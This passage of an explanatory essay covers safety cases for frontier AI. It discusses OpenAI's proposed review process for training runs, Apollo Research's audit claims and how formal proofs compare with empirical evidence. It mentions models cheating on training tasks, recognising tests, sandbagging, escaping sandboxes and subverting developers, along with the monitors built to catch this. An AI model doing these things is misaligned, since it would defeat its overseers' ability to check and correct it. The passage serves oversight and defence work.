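The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has a more basic objection, that engineers who have to show a system is safe will tend towards confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and overlooking evidence that it isn't. She thinks they should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. The Nimrod's safety case is a good example of this bias.

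Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should search for defeaters as seriously as engineers search for hazards. To use confirmation measures, assessors must also consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. This answers the objection only if somebody does the search properly. A team that wants to release its model can list doubts it already knows how to answer and choose a generous value for *b*. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that people from outside the company review the case with the explicit goal of finding flaws.

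### OpenAI's plan for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using safety cases well before release, during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

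The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and block a run if that rate passes a set threshold. Developers should also have models try to break out of their sandboxes, so that staff can find and close the gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

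The rules for people go further. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes a "dissent report" in which someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and there must be a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines it. After a serious incident, OpenAI wants developers to investigate the cause and publish their findings.

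The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's objection, and because each leader has a veto, one worried leader doesn't have to persuade the others. But the listed reviewers all work for the company, and they have to judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard. Under OpenAI's proposal, a run could meet every procedural requirement with a weak argument that the leaders happened to find convincing.

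Much also depends on the people involved. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. This rule would stop the run if everyone missed an alert, but not in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where staff answered the alert beforehand without stopping the evaluation.

The September guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has since introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

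By then OpenAI had also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the plan for Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
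- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

This is close to what a case for Q needs, because it adds facts about training and real work to the test results. The claims aren't fully independent, though. If OpenAI couldn't detect a model's reasoning about subversion, its finding that no model had attempted subversion would be much weaker evidence.

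Apollo will publish its findings and its limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of that promise.

### A proof as one part of a safety case

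An empirical safety case differs from a formal proof in how much it depends on base rates, what it can rule out and which premises need separate support, even though much of it can consist of deductive steps.

The share of similar programs that meet their specifications doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, and it only slightly affects an engineer's confidence that her proof is genuine. If just 1 in 1,000 such programs met its specification, an accepted proof with the likelihood ratio of 500,000 from the earlier example would still raise the probability that her program does to about 99.8%. A benchmark pass with a ratio of 5 would raise a probability of safety of 1 in 1,000 to only about 0.5%. An empirical case that relies on such a pass therefore needs a well-supported base rate, or strong evidence of other kinds.

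A valid proof also excludes every rival that breaks the specification, even one with a hidden switch, but only within the proof's model of the world. In seL4's case, that model leaves out timing. An empirical case can only make rivals less probable, and it usually needs different evidence for each one. In the cyber template, fine-tuning provides evidence against sandbagging, and experiments with real people provide evidence against a badly chosen threshold.

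An inability case needs independent justification for Q, since the test scores can't provide it. A proof that covers every input doesn't need Q, but its premises about the specification, the environment and the system in use still need independent justification, because the theorem gives no reason to believe them.

Goemans and colleagues list mathematical proofs, benchmarks and expert opinion among the kinds of evidence that can support a claim. For example, a developer might want to argue that a program written by an AI model won't expose customers' records. The developer could make a separate claim about each way the records might get out, and support one of these claims with a proof that the program never reads memory it shouldn't. To apply the proof to the deployed program, the developer would have to confirm that the company is running the same code, perhaps by comparing digital fingerprints,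 and would need test results or a supplier's record as evidence that the hardware works. To show that the memory rule is adequate, the developer could break the program on purpose and check that the verifier rejects it.

The developer would also need evidence that the program doesn't reveal records through its ordinary output or its timing, and that nobody has overlooked another route. The proof supports its own claim far more strongly than a benchmark could, but the conclusion that customers' records are safe is still inductive. The safety case would fail if someone later found a route the developer had missed, even though the theorem would still be true.
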